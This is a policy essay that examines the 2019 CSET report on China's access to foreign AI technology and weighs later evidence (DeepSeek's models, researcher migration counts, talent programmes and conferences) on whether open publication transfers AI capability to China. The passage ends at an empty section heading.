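# Does open publication of AI research transfer capability to China? The 2019 CSET report and the evidence since

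## What the 2019 report says

Technology transfer is the movement of technical knowledge or products from those who developed them to others who can use them, by legal or illegal means. Much of the technical knowledge in artificial intelligence (AI) is freely available through open publication, in which researchers post papers, code and data online without restricting who reads them. Readers in China have the same access as readers anywhere else. People in American technology policy disagree about whether reading this work also gives China capability, meaning the ability to build or run a system that performs a given task.

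*China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019) surveys the routes by which AI knowledge reaches China from abroad. It argues that China has many such routes, that most of the important ones are legal, and that hardly anyone outside China tracks what passes through them. Participants in the dispute over open publication cite the report, and many read it as claiming that openness gives China AI, which is a broader claim than the one it makes.

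William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang wrote the report at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Georgetown University set up in January 2019 to study how new technologies affect security. Hannas, the lead author, came to CSET from the Central Intelligence Agency. He testified to a House subcommittee that he had managed the agency's use of openly available Chinese technical material and built a programme to track China's transfers of American technology (*Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, 2023). Chang was a research analyst at CSET.

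Their survey is unclassified and draws mostly on public Chinese-language material online, such as ministry notices, company websites and the pages of expatriate associations. Hannas and Chang call their examples representative, don't try to be exhaustive, and exclude espionage cases. With this method they could establish that transfer routes exist and that people in AI use them, but not how much was transferred through each one.

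### Legal, illegal and extralegal transfer

Hannas and Chang sort the routes by legality. Legal transfers violate no statute of the country the technology comes from. They include buying a technology outright, buying the company that owns it, enrolling at an American university, signing a joint research agreement and going to a conference. Illegal transfers include espionage, hacking, copyright infringement and breaches of non-disclosure agreements.

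Extralegal transfers go through organisations that outsiders do not normally scrutinise, so nobody can know whether a given transfer is legal. The term does not imply that the transfer is illegal. As Hannas put it in 2023, "no one is looking." One example is the talent programme, a state scheme that pays researchers abroad to move to China, visit it or work with institutions there. Some of these schemes allow a scientist to stay in a post in the United States and send information back. China also has several hundred business parks and transfer centres that commercialise foreign technology, many of them for returning students. Professional associations of Chinese scientists in America are another example. Some claim more than 10,000 members and work with the local Chinese consulates.

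In their executive summary, Hannas and Chang judge that "the main practices enabling AI-related transfers are not illegal", and that cyber theft and industrial espionage "may or may not be employed". They are more careful in the body of the survey, where they write that most of the routes, considered alone, are not necessarily illegal. A joint laboratory, for example, is lawful even if someone in it passes on a trade secret. CSET's press office was less careful, stating flatly in the announcement that China uses illegal means as well as legal and extralegal ones.

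### Where publication comes in

None of the lists has an entry for publishing research, but several entries are related to it. "Conferences and colloquia" and "patent mining and exploitation" are among the legal transfers. Co-authorship of academic articles is one of sixteen routes that Hannas and Chang name for AI in particular. The closest match is "document acquisition facilities", institutes that collect foreign technical literature for Chinese users as part of a large science and technology intelligence system. Hannas and Chang class these institutes as extralegal, which is a little odd, since reading a published paper is legal almost everywhere. The label fits the institutes themselves better, because outsiders seldom see their work.

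The list of sixteen AI routes does not include document acquisition, however, and the chapter on AI has no example of it. The survey's AI evidence is about people, companies, laboratories and meetings, so it offers little support for the claim that Chinese laboratories depend on American papers.

Hannas and Chang link early access to the nature of AI in only one passage. They write that China's collectors first sought components for weapons and products, later the technology for making those components, and finally the basic science behind them. "Given the abstract nature of AI algorithms", they continue, China's ability to tap new developments early "is critical to its success." The implied reasoning is that an algorithm is a procedure that fits on a page, so whoever learns of it early has most of what there is to get, whereas someone with the drawings for a jet engine still needs the alloys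 and the machine tools. This is a serious argument for worrying about openness, but Hannas and Chang give it one sentence, which doesn't mention papers, and they offer no test of it. They also don't examine how much of an AI system fits on a page, which is an empirical question.

### The evidence

Official policy is the best-documented part. In its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to recruit top AI researchers worldwide through "special channels and policies", to help Chinese companies buy firms and open research centres abroad, and to encourage foreign companies to open centres in China. The Ministry of Education followed in 2018 with a plan for joint laboratories, visiting scholars and international conferences. These documents are good evidence of intent, but they don't show whether the recruitment happened. The introduction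 to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the State Council plan calls it an "aspirational document".

According to the survey, demand for foreign AI work did rise. Each year, the Chinese government calls for start-ups by scholars returning from abroad and lists up to ten fields it wants. AI was eighth on the 2018 list and second on the 2019 list. Hannas and Chang found AI or intelligent-manufacturing start-ups in returnee parks in 22 places, from Beijing to Zhuhai, and in every case the intellectual property came from work or study abroad.

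The survey cites 399 China-sponsored AI conferences from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a figure taken from a Chinese technology portal. Some of those conferences had not yet happened when the survey came out in September 2019. The figure also does not show how many foreigners attended, or whether they presented anything that was not already online.

The Thousand Talents Plan, the best known of the talent programmes, had stopped posting the names of its recruits, so CSET searched for the programme's name together with AI disciplines and capped the results at 100 examples. The recruits in that sample came overwhelmingly from the United States and were typically university professors, some of whom had received funding from the US Department of Defense. Without the total number of recruits, or of AI professors in America, 100 examples could be a large share of the field or a tiny one.

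International collaborators co-authored 53% of China's AI papers, according to a figure Hannas and Chang take from Tsinghua University's *China AI Development Report 2018*. They use it to qualify what they infer from China's having published more AI papers than any other country since 2006. They reason that this lead might mean knowledge was flowing mostly from China to the world, but that the inference is weaker because many of the papers were partly foreign work.

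The figure is almost certainly too high for Chinese AI papers as a whole. *International Collaboration in Selected Critical and Emerging Fields*, a brief by Boothby and Schneider for the US National Science Foundation, puts the share at 7% in 2009, 23% in 2015 and 16% in 2022. Laurenceson and Zhou's *Cross-border neural networks* (2019) used a different database and found 26.2% for 2018, compared with 41.5% for the United States. A report by the publisher Elsevier, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other partners, covered in Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* (January 2019), described Chinese AI researchers as "relatively isolated". Databases define "AI" differently, but that could hardly explain the gap between a fifth or a quarter and more than half.

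The 53% figure may describe a smaller group of papers, though this is only a guess. According to China Banking News' *China Accounts for 70% of Global Artificial Intelligence Funding* (2018), the Tsinghua team counted 369,588 Chinese AI papers from 1997 to 2017, of which 2,349 were highly cited. Foreign co-authors are more common on prominent papers. Laurenceson and Zhou found Australians on 3.3% of all Chinese AI papers in 2018, but on 10.2% of China's most-cited AI papers in 2017. Whatever caused the error, a lower share weakens the case that co-authorship is a major way for AI capability to reach China. It also removes much of the reason to qualify the claim that China contributes to AI research as well as drawing on it.

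### What the authors say they cannot measure

Hannas and Chang acknowledge that they can say little about who gains. Most of the big American technology companies had AI laboratories in China by 2019, and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory dates from 1998. Hannas and Chang write that they know of "no metric to gauge the marginal utility of these joint arrangements" for either country. They presume that Chinese government incubators in Silicon Valley and Boston benefit both countries, but say they lack the metrics to compare the benefits. They also describe the relative impact of lectures, partnerships and joint papers as "hard to measure".

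The 2019 CSET report found no credible count of Chinese students in AI-relevant graduate or postdoctoral work in the United States. It gives a very rough estimate of 2,600 to 3,500 and describes their long-term value to the country as "a mixed bag".

### The argument about creative advantage

Hannas and Chang spend several pages disputing the belief, reassuring to many Americans in 2019, that a country that copies will always be a step behind those that invent. They argue that China was already doing important work in fields it cared about, and that the scale of its investment made further successes likely. China could also pick up other people's ideas before anyone else saw their worth. They add that the ability to apply an innovation may matter more in practice than the ability to come up with it.

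These points have held up well. Even in the Tsinghua figures, China was slightly ahead on highly cited AI papers, with 2,349 to 2,241 for the US. In a later brief, CSET found that China's output of papers in the world's most-cited 5% rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. Citations are an imperfect measure of originality, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that China can only copy.

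Other parts of the argument have much weaker support. Hannas and Chang accept that China has historically shown less aptitude for "breakthrough" science, and they attribute this to cultural traditions that favour the concrete over the abstract. They say China excels at creativity that rearranges the elements of a known problem, as distinct from the kind that joins patterns from unrelated fields, which they call the western stereotype. They write that Asian and western scholars agree on these differences, and cite eight works published between 1964 and 2003. They also cite Hannas's own 2003 book, subtitled *How Asian Orthography Curbs Creativity*. Such broad generalisations about how a civilisation thinks are contested, and so is their remark that China attaches less stigma to the "use and abuse" of other people's models.

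The case against an American creative advantage does not depend on any of this. The authors partly concede this when they write that the Chinese diaspora and the internationalisation of science have made talk of what "China" can and cannot do "mostly meaningless". The stronger half of the argument has opposing implications for publication, because a country that can innovate by itself loses less when foreigners stop publishing, but one that is good at spotting and applying new ideas gets more out of each paper it reads.

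### The recommendations

Hannas and Chang have "low confidence" that persuasion or penalties will make China give up its transfer practices, so their proposals are about managing the problem from the American side. They make five:

1. Collect far more data on transfers, through a task force under the Director of National Intelligence.
2. Develop standards for judging which transactions benefit the United States and the world, including what is lost when countries fail to collaborate.
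3. Explain American concerns to companies, universities, foreign governments and foreign students, and warn them of the risks and penalties of some unsupervised transfers.
4. Make it easier for foreign AI students, researchers and entrepreneurs to stay in the United States and become citizens.
5. Expand America's own science and technology base, starting with schools.

None of the five restricts publication. The authors explicitly decline to propose lists of sanctioned technologies, though they allow that standards "can be a precursor to lists". They conclude that the benefits America's open research environment brings to the country and the world should be "cherished and encouraged".

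By 2023, Hannas had taken a harder position. His testimony that year included about eighteen proposals from him and Chang, one of which would ban anyone with a US government research grant from belonging to designated countries' talent programmes. They also asked for clearer laws on the transfer of American research to "at risk" countries. That request could be stretched to cover papers, but they did not propose limits on publishing, and they accompanied the request with a reminder that the United States benefits from foreign scientific exchange.

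### Access and capability

A Chinese state-guided exchange association lists on its website about 6,570 cases of what it calls foreign intellectual transfers. One is an AI technology for human-computer interaction that came from Iowa State University. The entry shows that work done in Iowa reached China, but not whether anyone there could then build something they couldn't build before, or whether a published paper would have served them just as well. Most of the evidence in the survey likewise shows access to foreign work, often in convincing detail, but does not measure any gain in capability.

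Hannas and Chang assert that China gains from foreign research. They call its reliance on foreign models "effective", and as their best evidence they point to China's parity with other countries in many disciplines, the spread of transfer programmes, and spending on foreign technology that at times rivalled the budget for domestic research. The spending statistics cover 1997 to 2005, well before the current wave of AI, and establish only that Chinese officials expected a return. Parity is a real outcome, but China's own research, which Hannas and Chang insist is strong, could also have produced it. Separating the two causes would require knowing what a Chinese laboratory could do before and after it obtained a foreign result.

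## What a published paper can and cannot carry

Technology transfer involves three separate steps. Access means someone in China reads the paper. Absorption means a laboratory there can reproduce the result and use it. Gain means the laboratory has the capability sooner than it would have without the paper.

### Access

*China's STI Operations*, a later CSET report by Hannas and Chang, describes more fully China's science and technology intelligence system, which includes the document-collecting institutes. The system's statutes date from 1958, and it supported China's nuclear weapons programme. About 100,000 collectors, analysts and field operatives work in it, and the profession has more than a dozen journals.

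The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean either information or intelligence. Hannas and Chang suggest that this may help explain why Chinese officials turn to open sources first, while American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting. The linguistic argument is rather weak, since Chinese also has an ordinary word for information, *xinxi*.

A machine learning researcher in Beijing probably gets little from this system, because she can download new papers the day they appear on arXiv, the free website where AI researchers post their work. The 100,000 workers cover all of science and technology, not only AI.

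The system may be more useful for choosing what to read. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) argue in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that physical access is now so easy that the main difficulty is picking out frontier work from millions of papers a year. People who sort, translate and summarise papers reduce that difficulty, mostly for officials and engineers outside the field. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) write in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese experts were closely tracking and translating American AI work, while relatively few Americans did the same with Chinese work. The United States could correct that imbalance by reading more Chinese research. Hannas himself, in remarks to Bloomberg that CSET reposted, called the gathering of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort.

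The First World War offers direct evidence that access matters. From 1914, journals reached the enemy camp late and scientists stopped meeting across the lines. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from the Central Powers. Iaria and colleagues collected the papers and references in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and found that the share of citations to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the other camp's pre-war papers did not drop in the same way, so scientists probably cited less of the newer work because they had not seen it, rather than out of hostility.

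To estimate the damage, they compared fields that had relied on different sources before the war. American biochemists had depended on top research from the other camp, while American biologists had depended on that from home. After 1914, the biochemists' publication output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the cut-off fields also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was at least twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

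The war also stopped visits and conferences, so the 30% includes the effect of losing those as well as journals. A Chinese AI laboratory that lost access to American papers today would be better placed than an American biochemist was in 1915, because so much of the strong AI research is now Chinese.

### Absorption

Someone who has read a paper may still be unable to do what it describes, partly because they lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing or by working with others and find hard to write down. In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser.

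A laboratory also needs absorptive capacity, the skills, staff and equipment that let it use knowledge from elsewhere. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term in 1990, argued that it depends largely on what an organisation already knows. The wartime data fit this idea. When scientists lost access to foreign work, the more productive half lost 5 to 15 times as much output, in absolute terms, as the less productive half, presumably because they had used foreign work more. In AI, absorptive capacity includes computing power, since training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips.

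Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli applied these ideas to weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships fairly quickly by drawing on its own industry. A modern stealth fighter has many more parts, which interact in ways designers cannot fully predict. Engineers solve the resulting problems by trial and error, and much of what they learn stays in their organisations' routines and is missing from stolen blueprints. Gilli and Gilli's main example is China's difficulty in matching the American F-22 fighter despite extensive espionage.

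This argument doesn't work well for algorithms. Code describes a procedure exactly, and a researcher who doubts a published method can often test it by running the code. Open weights, the released parameters of a trained model, require even less of the recipient, who can use the model without knowing how to train one. Chips are much more like fighters. Imbrie and colleagues point out that each stage of the semiconductor supply chain needs specialised expertise that takes time to master.

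Training a large model falls somewhere in between. In the paper on its R1 model, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017, on mathematics problems. With one setting at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's own algorithm. With the setting at 1.0, it did almost as well. A team that had only the 2017 paper and the usual code might have concluded that the method was poor. While building its V3 model, DeepSeek (2024) also found that its NVIDIA chips kept only about 14 bits of precision in a key calculation, and it had to work around this. Engineers usually learn such things on the job. Once DeepSeek had written them down, they were no longer tacit, and other teams did not have to discover them for themselves.

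Studies of research topics give a rough idea of how long China as a whole took to absorb published research. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, found that China's mix of AI topics in the 2000s looked more like America's in the 1990s than America's in the 2000s. The gap closed after 2010. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, used a different measure and found that the lag disappeared in 2018. They credit open papers and algorithms, but also China's diaspora, its returning scholars and weakly protected data.

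Chinese researchers could already read much of the American literature in the 2000s, so a lack of access probably doesn't explain most of the lag. The lag more likely ended because China's skills, funding and staff grew. Neither study measures capability, because two countries can work on the same topics with very different success.

### Gain

Suppose an American laboratory finds a new training method in month 0. If it keeps the method secret, an employee who moves to a Chinese rival will bring it along in month 4. Without that employee, the rival would rediscover the method in month 9. If the laboratory instead publishes at once, the rival has the method in month 0. Publication then saves the rival four months rather than nine, because the method would have leaked in month 4 anyway.

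The rival may also lack the chips to use the method when it arrives. If it will have enough chips in month C, and the method would leak in month L or be open to rediscovery in month R, then immediate publication saves it:

months saved = max(C, min(L, R)) − C

Changing the invented numbers changes the answer a great deal:

| Situation | Leak (L) | Rediscovery (R) | Chips ready (C) | Months saved by publication |
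|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Staff rarely move | 12 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Rival is close to the same idea | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hard idea, no early leak | 30 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Rival is waiting for chips | 4 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

Publication helps a rival most when the idea is hard to discover independently, would otherwise stay secret, and is the only thing the rival lacks. If the idea would have leaked before the rival had the hardware to use it, publication saves the rival no time.

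In practice, nobody knows these dates in advance. If the leak in the original example has only an even chance of happening, the expected saving rises to 6.5 months. Tacit knowledge reduces the saving. Suppose the rival needs three months to get the method working from a paper, but only one with a new colleague who has used it before. Publication then gives the rival a working method in month 3 instead of month 5, saving two months.

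### What DeepSeek borrowed

DeepSeek's models are a good real example because the company described them in unusual detail. V3, released in December 2024, is a general language model. R1 followed in January 2025 and adds training in step-by-step reasoning to V3's base model.

Much of V3 comes from published foreign work. Its basic design is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. V3 is also a "mixture of experts", a network that sends each word fragment to a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time. GShard, a paper by Google researchers, had described a large version of this design, and DeepSeek made the experts smaller and kept some of them always on. The idea of training a model to predict several word fragments ahead came from a 2024 paper by Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, though DeepSeek's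 version predicts them in sequence rather than in parallel. DeepSeek's method of keeping chips busy while data moves between them uses a technique from ZeroBubble, a paper by researchers in Singapore.

Other parts are DeepSeek's own. Multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in its previous model, compresses the data that a model must hold in memory as it generates text. DeepSeek also found a way to spread work evenly among the experts that relies much less on the usual training penalty, which can make the model worse. It built on earlier studies to develop a finer-grained way to train with 8-bit numbers, and was the first to show that such training works on a very large model.

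R1 has a similar history. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to answer questions and training makes its better answers more likely. PPO needs a second model, usually about as big as the first, to predict how well an answer will do. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, drops the second model. It samples a group of answers to each question, 16 in R1's case, and compares each with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

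If 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the algorithm gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero with this algorithm alone, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

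A paper can describe GRPO in a page, as the reasoning in the 2019 CSET report would suggest, but it can't contain the model that GRPO needs as a starting point. Training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. Training R1 from V3 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, about a twentieth as much. GRPO was therefore cheap to use only for someone who already had a model like V3. DeepSeek has released V3's weights, so that now includes anyone with enough hardware to run and train it.

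### R1 and o1

OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months later and roughly matched o1 in mathematics, scoring 79.8% on AIME 2024 against o1's 79.2%. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and far behind on a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from mainland China.

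OpenAI published no paper on o1, so DeepSeek cannot have learned the method from one. It could draw on older published work, including PPO, and on GRPO, which its own researchers had published in early 2024, months before o1. OpenAI had also shown publicly that the approach worked, which helps a laboratory a lot in deciding how to use its computing time. A full paper on o1, released with OpenAI's preview, would have saved DeepSeek four months at most. It would probably have saved less, since DeepSeek was already using an R1-series model to improve V3 by December 2024.

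Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is another possible explanation for R1 besides publication. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that V3 may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. It says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not add such answers on purpose.

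That is the company's own account, and copied answers could well have improved the base model. They are a less convincing explanation for the jump in R1-Zero's scores, which came during training that graded its answers as right or wrong. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less to copy.

DeepSeek needed chips no matter where its ideas came from. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Those rules may also have influenced what DeepSeek worked on. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on saving computing power after the United States tightened its controls in 2022, although other things changed in those years too.

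Theft is harder to assess because a company that had stolen a method would be unlikely to disclose it. DeepSeek's papers contain no sign of theft. DeepSeek could plausibly have built R1 from the earlier papers and its own additions, so theft isn't needed to explain the model, but it can't be ruled out.

### The flow in the other direction

DeepSeek published R1's method and released the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any reuse. American laboratories can learn from GRPO just as DeepSeek learned from PPO. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Two of them were versions of Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, so technology that had gone from the United States to China became available to Americans again in modified form.

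Scientists now use Chinese models a great deal. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million articles and found about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used a language model for research. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models, most of which are open-weight, appeared in 22.0% of papers that used a single model family. They also appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several families, nearly as many as OpenAI's GPT (64.6%).

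Much of this use is in China. Dunivin estimates that among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 37.1% of those from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. However, Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The results probably differ because researchers can engage with a model without making it a paper's only tool. On either measure, Chinese models have many users abroad.

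American software developers and researchers at American companies also use Chinese models. But Jin and colleagues found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek in American patents, which often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Llama. They suspect that companies use Chinese models commercially but avoid naming them for legal and political reasons. This is plausible, but their data don't show how much use goes unreported. Some recent use would also be missing because patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing.

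The gap between open and closed models is now largely a gap between China and the United States. According to Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, the best closed models' lead over the best open-weight ones shrank from 8% to 1.7% on some benchmarks between early 2024 and early 2025. At the end of 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest public American models, which are closed, by some months. The leading American laboratories also have better unreleased models, so the full gap is wider.

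Imbrie and colleagues predicted in 2020 that advances in algorithms were unlikely to give either country a durable advantage, because the field was fairly open. They thought America's strength in semiconductors would be harder to copy, at least in the near term. The prediction about algorithms has held up well so far. American laboratories still lead, but they have to keep finding new methods to stay a few months ahead.

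## What conferences and the movement of researchers add

A reader of DeepSeek's R1 paper can learn which training settings worked. The people who trained R1 also know many that failed, and they may recognise the problem when a colleague's training run goes wrong. Collins's laser builders had to get this kind of tacit knowledge from someone with a working laser. A researcher who changes jobs takes this knowledge with her and can teach it to her new colleagues.

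A researcher who moves from California to Beijing can't bring her old employer's chips, training data or team, and what she knows about a particular model soon goes out of date. Her skill at choosing and running experiments lasts much longer, so China probably gains more from the work she goes on to do there than from what she remembers about her last employer.

The United States gains in the same way when a Chinese researcher educated in China up to her first degree stays in California and spends her career at American institutions. This is why Hannas and Chang could treat study abroad and talent programmes as routes of transfer and still recommend more immigration. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, points out that even researchers who eventually leave first spend years producing papers, patents and products in American institutions.

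A researcher who stays may still pass on information, and some talent programmes expect this. Counts of who stays therefore record where people work, but not all the information they share.

### Who stays and who leaves

Four counts of Chinese AI researchers seem at first to disagree:

| People counted | Result | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese graduates of US doctoral programmes in AI, data to 2018 | 91% still in the US after five years | Recent graduates, and students who never went to the US |
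| 100 researchers of Chinese origin at US institutions in 2019 | 87 in the US and 10 in China by late 2025 | Anyone who left before 2019 or arrived later |
| More than 10,000 authors at a leading AI conference in 2025 | 69% of those of Chinese origin work in China | Researchers who don't publish there |
| 271 authors of DeepSeek papers | 53.5% have spent their whole careers in China | Anyone who never worked on a DeepSeek paper |

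The 91% comes from CSET's 2019 report *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which used the career histories of people with AI doctorates from American universities. CSET's five-year stay rate for international graduates of all nationalities was more than 80%. Surveys of graduates' intentions are consistent with these rates. *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, a Good Authority article by the researchers behind the CSET data, notes that in any year from 2005 to 2018, only about 10% of Chinese doctoral graduates in computer science planned to leave. But the CSET data end in 2018, so the five-year rates cover only people who graduated by about 2013, when relations between the two countries were better and China had fewer good jobs in AI.

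Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) made a more recent count in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They sampled 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Exactly 100 of them had taken a first degree in China and were at an American institution. Six years later, 87 of those 100 were still in the United States, where 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were still completing doctorates or postdoctoral posts. Three others had gone to third countries. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone means the true stay rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, so the study can't show whether the rate has changed since CSET's report.

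The ten who went to China have had a large influence for such a small group. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, was lead author on widely cited papers as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the strongest with open weights. How much capability a 10% departure rate transfers therefore depends heavily on who leaves. Some of the benefit of Moonshot's work has returned to the United States, because American start-ups now build products on Kimi.

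### Why China's share is growing

The Carnegie Endowment's China centre published a much larger count, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, in September 2026. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, using career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission platform (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

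Over those three years, researchers with a first degree from China rose from 46% to 57% of authors, and the proportion of these researchers working in China rose from 57% to 69%. Either change alone would have raised China's share to about 33%, so the two contributed about equally.

These results are compatible with the high stay rates. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States stayed, while more of the younger ones apparently never went. Ma and Yang suggest that China's AI industry now offers more jobs and that American visa rules have become stricter.

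However, the 69% includes both people who never left China and people who earned a doctorate in America and returned, so it can't show how much of China's growth comes from training at home and how much from returning researchers. The study probably also understates American strength in the most advanced models, because the companies that build them publish only part of their research.

Ma and Yang also found that about 30 researchers of Chinese origin work in the United States for every American in China, down from 46 in 2022. The ratio measures where researchers work, not how many move each year. A Chinese researcher who returns from Stanford doesn't count as an American in China, so the ratio is a poor measure of how many return.

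### Where DeepSeek's researchers came from

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined where DeepSeek's staff had trained. They looked up everyone credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications that records the institutions researchers list on their papers. Of the 201 researchers with usable records, 111 had listed only Chinese institutions.

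In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, extended its first study to cover seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had at least one American affiliation. Among authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China.

That 70.3% is not a general return rate, because the sample is drawn from DeepSeek's papers and misses most Chinese researchers who stay abroad. One who took a doctorate at Stanford and then settled at Google, for example, would be unlikely to write a paper for DeepSeek.

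70.3% is strangely low for people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. One possible reason is that OpenAlex has mixed up people with the same name. The American institutions listed in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and ORCID, an organisation that issues identity numbers to researchers. Zegart and Johnston also list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who have moved back and forth between China and the United States, although press profiles describe a career spent in China.

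Errors of this kind would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so the true share with wholly Chinese careers may be above 53.5%. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who took a master's degree in America but published nothing there would appear never to have left China.

Zegart and Johnston describe American universities as stepping stones in a one-way transfer of knowledge to China. Their data offer some support, since most authors with American ties were later in China. But 31 of the 49 such authors in the first study had spent only one year in the United States, and a list of affiliations can't show what anyone learned.

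DeepSeek's mostly homegrown team is better evidence about how researchers are trained. It suggests that China can now produce many of the people it needs for advanced AI work, and that keeping Chinese students out of American universities would not have stopped DeepSeek from hiring most of its team. Those people may still have had foreign help, because students in China read the same papers as students elsewhere and some of their professors trained abroad. A professor who returns from the United States can pass on American research habits to many students who have never left China.

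### Talent programmes since 2019

China stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan but kept recruiting. Reuters reported in 2023 that a programme called Qiming had replaced the plan and offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $400,000 to $700,000).

The best evidence on what these programmes achieve concerns a branch of Thousand Talents for younger scientists in all fields. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang reported in *Science* in 2023 that its recruits were strong researchers, though mostly not the best of their generation. After returning to China, they published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad, which Shi and colleagues attribute mainly to more funding and larger teams. If the same holds in AI, these programmes work more by giving capable people the means to do more research in China than by collecting foreign secrets.

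China has since tried to attract people with no family ties to the country. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that over the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants. The 30-to-1 ratio suggests that few Americans in AI have accepted these offers. China's AI workforce still grows mostly through its own graduates.

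### What attending a conference adds

NeurIPS publishes its papers online, so a researcher in Shanghai can study the methods and results as closely as an attendee can.

At a conference poster, attendees can ask the authors what they tried first, why they dropped it and whether the method works on a larger model. NeurIPS (2026) describes its workshops as a less formal setting for exchanging ideas, and also runs a company exhibition and a careers site. A laboratory could hire someone its staff met at a conference, which may help it more than any detail they picked up in conversation. However, authors decide what to reveal, and company researchers usually have to keep unpublished work confidential.

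In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual conference, which let researchers measure how presenting a paper affects its citations. Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Ben McQuillin compared papers from the cancelled programme with papers from other years and from a similar conference. They found that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. So meetings affect which work people notice, even when they could read it anyway. The effect may be smaller for a prominent AI paper, which thousands of people discuss online before the conference starts.

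The 399 China-sponsored conferences that Hannas and Chang cite may matter even less as a source of technical detail. Their three examples from 2019 are a fair for secondary school students, a summit on AI in health and a UNESCO conference on education. Organisers could have used such events to make contacts, but people are unlikely to learn how to train a better model there.

### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

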